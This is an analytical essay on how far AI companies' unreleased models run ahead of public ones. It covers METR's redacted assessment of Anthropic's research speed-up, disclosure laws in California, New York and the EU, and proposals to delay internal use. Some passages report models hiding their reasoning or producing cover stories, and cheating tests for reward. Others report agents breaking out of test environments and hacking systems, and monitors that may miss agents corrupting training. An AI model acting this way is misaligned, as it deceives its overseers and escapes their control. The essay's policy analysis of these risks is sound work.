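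He also expects the lag to grow. Preparing a release takes people and compute away from research, and each lost week means more missed progress when research is moving faster. The benefit of a release also shrinks by comparison, because selling today's models a little sooner would earn a company far less than being first to build AI much smarter than people.

Patel's main evidence is a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). The fund estimates that Anthropic's own use of Claude is roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Relative to customers' use, that is more than a fourfold increase. The fund also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

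These are a fund's estimates, and they don't show that customers no longer matter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If customers used less than 30% of that, they paid $17 billion for less than $3 billion of compute, or at least $570,000 for every $100,000 of compute. The researcher guessed that the same $100,000 of compute was worth $1 million in research. On these figures, research is the more valuable use, but by less than a factor of two. Both figures are also averages, and the next $100,000 of compute would probably be worth less in either use.

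The best reply to Patel is that a lab can't afford the research without revenue from customers. Anthropic has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, and if it stopped releasing better models, its customers would soon leave for OpenAI or Google. Some investors will fund a lab that has nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion within a year, but that would pay for less than a month of Anthropic's compute.

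Competition gives labs a reason to keep selling models, but not to sell their best ones. A lab only has to offer something better than its rivals do. If it is three months ahead, it can hold each model back for about three months without falling behind, but if it waits six months, a rival will have the better product for the last three. Competition therefore limits the delay to roughly the length of the leader's lead.

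On this reasoning, the gap will widen greatly only if one lab pulls far ahead or the leading labs all hold back together. Neither has happened yet. Google soon caught up with Astra. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview publicly, but later sold a model of the same class as Fable 5. These releases don't refute Patel's forecast, which is about a later stage when AI does much more of the research. The research feedback loop could give one lab a long lead, and a shared fear of misuse or political trouble could lead several to hold back at once. Patel wants a rule tying a lab's internal use of a model to its public release.

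### How state secrecy differs

A company can release a model the same week it decides to, but a government agency usually has to follow classification rules that make secrecy the default. American officials classify information as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a reason connected to their job.

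A government agency that uses a commercial model might classify only its own training data, tools, targets or test results. By default, American agencies declassify most records after 25 years, but they can exempt some for longer, so an agent built in 2026 could stay secret until 2051 or later.

Classified contracts also limit what the supplier can disclose. The US government lists most ordinary contracts in a public database but leaves out classified ones. A company with a classified contract may be unable to name the customer, describe the work or publish how well its agent performed, and most of its employees may not know the contract exists.

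Government staff face much harsher penalties for talking than company staff do. A company employee who describes an unreleased model to a journalist risks being fired and sued, although stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. Under American law, disclosing some kinds of classified information can bring ten years in prison. Many intelligence officers also have to submit their writing for official review for the rest of their lives. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. China's rules are broader in some respects, because its state secrets law, revised in 2024, also covers "work secrets", which are not formally state secrets but could do harm if disclosed.

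Governments lack most of the reasons companies have to release their agents. An intelligence agency has no sales to lose and no shareholders to impress, and it can't attract recruits by showing them a classified AI agent. Congress's intelligence committees can demand information about secret programmes, but they generally can't share it with the public.

The two kinds of secrecy can overlap. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that AI companies will merge with government projects or come partly under state control, and they expect many of the same concerns about internal deployment to remain. If an agency classified its work with a company's unreleased model, the company could no longer disclose that work on its own.

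## How far public knowledge lags behind

Two measures describe how far the public is behind an AI company. The release lag is the delay in time, and the capability gap is how much better the company's best internal model is than its best public one. Anthropic is the easiest company to study because an outside evaluator has published scores for several of its unreleased models. From February to September 2026, its staff were an average of about two months of progress ahead of its customers, at the current pace. News of what the internal models were doing sometimes took longer than that to come out.

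### From time to ability

If a company eventually releases every model it makes, the average gap is

capability gap = release lag × rate of progress

Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, each 6 points better than the last on some index, and its staff get each one a month before the public. The staff are 6 points ahead for one month in every three and level for the other two, so on average they are 2 points ahead, which is one month of progress at 24 points a year. If the rate of progress doubled and the lag stayed at a month, the average gap would double.

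Companies don't release every model in the order they built it. If a company sells a weaker model while keeping its best one private, the best model's release lag overstates how far behind the public is. A model that never goes on sale has an endless release lag, but the capability gap closes as soon as a public model matches it. The capability gap is therefore a better guide than the release lag to what outsiders are missing.

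### Anthropic's lead over its own customers

The most useful scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It combines many benchmarks, including some that only Anthropic has, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In November METR published a chart of AECI scores that included unreleased models, each placed at the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it.

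Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses this chart to compare the best internal and public scores on each day from late February, when staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got a model listed only as Model 4. The average gap was about 5 points. Variations on the calculation gave 4.5 and 5.4, the higher of which accounts for a period when customers lost access to Claude Fable.

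Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of scores that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025 and 28.8 afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) uses almost the same recent rate, 29 points a year, for METR's newer chart.

| Gap in AECI points | At 15.5 points a year | At 28.8 points a year |
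|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 4.5 | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 5.4 | 4.2 months | 2.3 months |

The right-hand column is the better estimate of how long the public must wait for the same ability. The other column shows how large the gap would have seemed at 2025's pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as they did this autumn, a 2.1-month lead means the internal model's time horizon is about 50% longer than the public model's.

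The top row gives dprkay's argument that the lag is only a matter of weeks. Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, appear on METR's chart at the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay infers that each is a different version of the same underlying model as the public one at that date. But the gap tends to be smallest just after a public release. Brinton's average also includes the weeks when Anthropic had a much stronger model that it hadn't yet released to customers.

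*Model access for third parties* predicted a longer lag, with public models three to six months behind the best internal ones. At the current pace, that would be a gap of 7 to 14 points, well above Brinton's average. But some models have taken three to six months to come out.

### Unreleased models since GPT-4

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, about seven months later. The company said it spent six months making the model safer and better at following instructions. A comment on *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimates the same interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at anywhere from two to nine months, because Anthropic sold two versions under that name and Dario Amodei was vague about when training took place. These intervals start at the end of training, so they are longer than the release lag,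 which starts when most of the staff can use the model.

During a seven-month delay, time horizons would double at the older pace and grow almost fourfold at this autumn's.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of this lag. Anthropic's staff had an early version in late February 2026. In April the company announced the model but gave it only to a small group of partners (eleven, according to Citizen Hacker, an anonymous website). *Beware delaying public deployment* says Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting". It also mentions US export controls that delayed Claude Fable and government restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so companies don't always control how long the lag lasts.

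Customers got Claude Opus 4.7 while they waited. According to a reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic said Opus 4.7 was on the trend from before Mythos Preview. Customers therefore saw steady progress, while Anthropic's staff had a model well above the trend. The article's title describes the jump as more than eight months of progress in two. Eight months of progress at the old rate is about 10 points, so the gap was probably well above its average for part of the spring.

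OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra internally by August 2026, and customers had it by the end of September, which suggests a lag of at least several weeks. There seems to be no public date for when most of OpenAI's staff got access, so outsiders can't calculate the lag as they can for Anthropic from METR's chart.

Outsiders know of some models only through their results, such as the unreleased version of Claude used in November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. These results show that the companies had models this good at mathematics by a certain date, but not how far those models were ahead of public ones, because nobody has published what the best public models would achieve with the same budget and expert help.

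Part of the labs' apparent secret lead in ability comes from their higher spending. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a 36-hour research run at a lab, which used 31 million tokens, with the roughly 3 million that someone on a $200 monthly plan could use in the same time. At list prices the lab's run would cost about $1,250, which a determined customer could pay. But OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 agents for its Navier-Stokes proof. If each agent used as many tokens as the run in Parekh's example, the bill would be about $12.5 million.

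### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's chart comes from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI, and by how much. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

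According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed METR forecasts for a future model, which few outsiders see. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

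*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic's own measurements have changed, but it is not an independent test of the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

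The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied how it analysed the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the scores about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

METR gets only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger.

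The baseline was already fast by the standards of the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, one month into METR's baseline period. If METR is right, Anthropic has roughly doubled the baseline pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors had a large influence in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

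If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the growth on a multiplicative scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8), not 80% faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also uses 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 times at the ends of the range that METR would not find surprising.

Most of this gain still comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

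In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research. The two companies may differ in how much their research has sped up, or they may have measured different things. Google's conclusion came from its own staff.

### What Anthropic kept out of the assessment

Readers cannot check METR's conclusions properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become), and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. dprkay points out that one researcher's favourite explanation for the speed-up appears in the assessment only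 as a redacted factor other than AI.

Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a description of exactly what made research faster would be useful to OpenAI and Google, but it also means that the most valuable evidence is the hardest to publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

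METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public charts. That may be so, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Full publication would let others debate the number but might not settle it.

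Access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Halfway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

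### What Anthropic said in August

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version that was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted by Brinsa). From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

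The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it presented a close and uncertain call as a plain "not yet". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

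That depends partly on how much of the speed-up AI has to cause. The overall pace of progress has probably doubled, but METR's best guess is that AI alone has sped it up about 1.7 times. The policy as Cotra describes it requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, which favours her reading, but the measurements are too rough to settle the question.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The public learned of that possibility on November 5, about 16 weeks later, or about twice the average gap for the models themselves.

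*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey and said it overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before taking it over completely.

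Some disclosures concern problems the company itself had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The public found out in August 2026, 15 months after the gap began. Until then, even an outsider who read every company document would not have known about it.

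### How much faster employees really are

People inside the companies often report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and experienced developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

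Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose people's own work takes half of each research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If the work went 12 times as fast, the project would go only 1.85 times as fast, and even infinitely fast work would only double the project's speed. Waiting for experiments would be an obvious barrier to further acceleration. METR saw no such barrier, so either the poll exaggerated the gain or AI is also helping Anthropic to learn more from each experiment. The redactions make it hard to tell which.

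Code output is a more objective measure, but it is also flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. An agent can write 200 lines where a person would have written 50.

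Kwa (2026), one of the METR researchers who introduced the time horizon, argues that the figure is still informative. He finds under several standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line is as useful as one written before 2025. His argument depends on that assumption, which Anthropic's caveat puts in doubt. Others at METR disagree with him.

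Engineering gains speed up AI progress even less because better methods are only part of what drives it. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better methods account for about 60 to 80% of progress, with most of the rest coming from more training compute and data. If the contribution from compute and data had not sped up, methods would have to improve 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. METR's headline figure therefore implies a larger speedup in research than it first appears to, although hiring accounts for some of it.

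### What employees told Axios

Mills reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of her anonymous sources think researchers can fix the safety problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the companies would put profits first.

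Companies train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Developers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a cover story. If so, outsiders also lack knowledge of how models misbehave, which no capability index would measure.

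OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. As Mills reports their replies, neither company disputed that the internal models are much stronger. Anthropic's head of alignment research had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

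The description "far more powerful" is hard to reconcile with a lag of about two months, but both could be accurate. Brinton's data end in late September, and the models that alarmed employees in November may be newer. A model can also be far ahead in mathematics or hacking while its average score across many benchmarks is only slightly higher. Mills's report is strong evidence that many insiders are alarmed, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gap because it gives no scores and people worried enough to talk to a journalist may not be typical of their colleagues.

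### What public models leave out

Public models are the relevant ones for a business choosing an agent, because outsiders cannot buy the others, but they are a much poorer guide to how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz explains that someone who plots only public models can reasonably see a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress at the same pace before and after. The newer internal models make that reading much less plausible. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to METR's 1.9.

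Some of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve. dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data well. Mythos is a larger model than Opus, so some of its advantage could come from size instead of faster research. dprkay guesses that progress has recently reached about twice the old rate but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. At 1.5 times, Brinton's 5 points would represent about 2.6 months, so the estimated lag does not depend much on who is right.

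The assessment surprised some well-informed forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues make forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They had been uncertain whether AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029, and the highest chance any of them had given it was 50%. After reading METR's estimate, they all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

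Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. But outsiders had good reason to discount those statements, because the companies were raising money. METR's involvement made the claim more credible, even though most of the evidence stayed hidden. Forecasts that changed this much after one report will probably change again after the next.

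Outsiders can also overestimate the private models. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times longer than those Naam derived from real work inside OpenAI and Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible, because Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while agents still struggle with the vague requests that fill much of a working day. Outsiders who judge only by public models will tend to underestimate how good the companies' best models are at tasks with clear answers, but anyone who extrapolates from the Riemann proof will tend to overestimate how much of an ordinary job those models could do.

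## Rules and proposals for disclosing unreleased models

AI companies now have to disclose some information about the models they keep private. Rules in California and the European Union cover at least some internal use, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. But most of the reports go to regulators, and the public sees little of them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places its main duties on large frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must assess whether their own use of a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must send a confidential summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable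 schedule they choose. They must also publish a general framework that explains how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions as California's law. It also requires developers to register with the state and to report serious incidents sooner, but it lacks California's protections for employees who raise safety concerns.

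The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that signs gives the EU's AI Office a framework describing how it manages risk. When it puts a model on the market, it must also provide a detailed Model Report, including how the company has used the model to develop others. The AI Office may therefore get the details of a model's internal use only once the model is on the market.

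| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers active in New York | Companies that signed the Code |
| What they report about internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | General framework, then a Model Report once the model is on the market |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
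| How often | Every three months | Every three months | When risks or capabilities change materially |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | The framework but not the summaries | The framework but not the summaries | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

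SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

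### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three ways a private model could escape these rules. One is that the line between research and deployment is unclear. Under both state laws, a company must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". If 50 researchers spend two months using a new model to write experimental code, the company could call this testing, while a regulator could call it extensive use.

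The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption covers the use of AI to speed up commercial model development, because the Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. By the same reasoning, the model inside that system would count as on the market, and the company would owe the AI Office a detailed Model Report. But for models that stay inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the general framework. The limits of the exemptions were still untested when they wrote in January 2026.

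Another gap is that private models can change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools in February. The company decides whether each change is large enough to disclose. Fifty changes that each improve a model by 1% would together improve it by 64%, even if none seemed important on its own.

The third gap is that regulators lack information. A model on sale attracts complaints, news coverage and outside research, but a private one may leave no trace outside the company. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register will list developers, but not the models they use internally. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no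 independent way to check the summaries, whereas America's nuclear regulator keeps inspectors inside power plants.

### The European inquiries

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are an early test of this analysis. Both companies had disclosed that agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

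The line between research and deployment is unclear, and some lawyers already argue that the research exemption covers this kind of testing. Kwon and Casper suggest that the answer may depend on what else the company was doing with the model. The exemption looks fairly strong if the model ran only in a test environment, but if staff were already using it for everyday work, the company had arguably put it into service. Only the company knows when that use began, so the legal uncertainty makes the regulator's lack of information worse.

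The Commission began asking questions after the companies had disclosed the incidents. OpenAI's incident also had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which could have reported it. If an agent had damaged only its developer's systems, outsiders might never have known. The EU Code requires companies to report serious incidents even when the model is unreleased, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The inquiries therefore support Kwon and Casper's point that a regulator's power to demand information is useful mainly after something else has drawn its attention.

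### What investors and the FTC have learned

Laws written for other purposes have also led companies to disclose some information. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its public risk report in August had sounded more reassuring. Investors can sue a company that omits an important risk from a share-sale filing, so its lawyers have a reason to be frank. But these rules are meant to protect investors, and most of what the filing revealed was financial. OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to publish a comparable document.

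The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The FTC can demand original documents, which could reveal much more than a quarterly summary. But the public has so far learned little about unreleased models from these demands, and the agency generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

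### What companies could disclose

The laws require companies to assess and report risks but let them choose which facts to include. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose a list of questions for companies to answer. The questions cover any model used internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. This is sensible because the internal version can be riskier than the one on sale.

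| Category | Example question | Why a company might hesitate to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Rivals could learn about a new model early |
| Usage | Do the models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | The answer could reveal how the company works |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Attackers could learn about weaknesses |
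| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, such as a model changing its own weights? | The answer could expose poor internal controls |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can protect most trade secrets by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get a short summary, while regulators and independent evaluators would get the full answers in confidence. A company could also delay publishing some facts, or report a trend in its compute use without the actual amount. Companies already publish some information of this kind. Anthropic has said that its staff were four times as productive on average with Claude Mythos Preview.

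Confidentiality protects a company's trade secrets better than it protects the company from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator could still find the company's practices inadequate. They also worry that publicly reporting a large shift of compute towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own research.

If companies won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: what bad behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last would be particularly useful because a falling percentage would be a sign that AI was taking over the research, and disclosing it would reveal very little to rivals about the methods. But a high percentage would be reassuring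 only if the experts had time to review the changes properly.

Under one proposal, companies would file a new report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. A fixed 90-day schedule would not be enough by itself, because if a company kept a model private for 60 days, there would be a one-in-three chance that no report fell due in that time. Requiring reports of significant changes could fill this gap, but the company would usually decide what was significant.

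### Who checks the reports

Charnock and colleagues recognise that a company could understate its risks if nobody checked its answers. Companies have begun letting outsiders check them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR was the first to get employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic and other companies had already promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

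The terms for outside reviews have improved. Anthropic could veto publication of one review of its August risk report, though it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Under the newer terms, which covered November's redacted assessment, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the removals.

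OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed published reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Such assessments would be a much stronger check than occasional reviews that a company can end when it likes.

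*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the best argument against leaving the details to trusted evaluators. Auditors normally check a company against an accepted standard, but there is no accepted way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the company trained the model to pass it. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence so they can work out what the standard should be. This argument is weaker for simple facts, such as how many employees can use a model, which an auditor can check without new science.

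### Making companies wait

Dario Amodei would go beyond disclosure and limit what companies can do with a new model. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development of AI capabilities. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government influence the overall pace of development.

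Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait applies only to research on making future models more capable, so Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research.

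Waiting gives a company time to find problems before they affect the next model. Anthropic says a separate delay in training its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

A waiting period would probably slow AI only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,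 considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

A waiting period alone also doesn't inform the public, because a company could wait 90 days and then use the model privately for another year. Patel would therefore require the company to release the model and keep it publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule that companies could use only publicly released models for their own research and development.

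Suppose a company finishes training a model on January 1 and needs 60 days to prepare it for release. Under Amodei's 60-day rule, it could start using the model to build a successor on March 2, whether or not it had released the model. Under Brinton's rule, it could also start on March 2, but only if it released the model that day. Under Patel's rule, it would have to wait until May 31, after customers and outside researchers had used the model for three months.

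Patel's rule would also change companies' incentives. Today, a company can keep improving its models while it delays their release. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that well-meant safety delays may therefore do harm by widening the gap between internal and public models. If research had to wait for release, a safety delay would slow research too. But companies would then have a reason to rush their safety work, so regulators would need to set a minimum standard for release.

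### Informing the public without a delay

METR has proposed telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which is about what companies do, this proposal is about what people know. METR has made a related argument since at least January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises the assumption that unreleased models are safe. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier, forecasting a model's abilities before training it, and disclosing more during development.

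Once a model is public, anyone can test what it can do, and the company can't easily hide its weaknesses by publishing selected results. But customers can't see how many copies the company runs internally, what those copies have access to, or how often they misbehave. To learn this, outsiders need disclosures about internal use, even if every model eventually goes on sale.

Publishing safety results could also make a delay before release more useful. If a company publishes its main results on the first day of a 60-day delay, other researchers can use that time to look for mistakes in them. Otherwise, only the company's own staff and evaluators can use it to look for problems.

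### Misuse and help to rivals

The most serious objection to Patel's amendment is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills believed this was already true of the strongest internal models. Patel replies that a model the company can't trust with the public is not safe enough to help build a more powerful one. He argues that if monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch agents secretly corrupting the next model's training.

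His reply is persuasive when the danger comes from the model itself, but less persuasive when it comes from the user. A model that follows every instruction might be reasonably safe with a few hundred vetted employees and very dangerous with millions of anonymous customers. A company could therefore have good reason to use such a model internally without releasing it.

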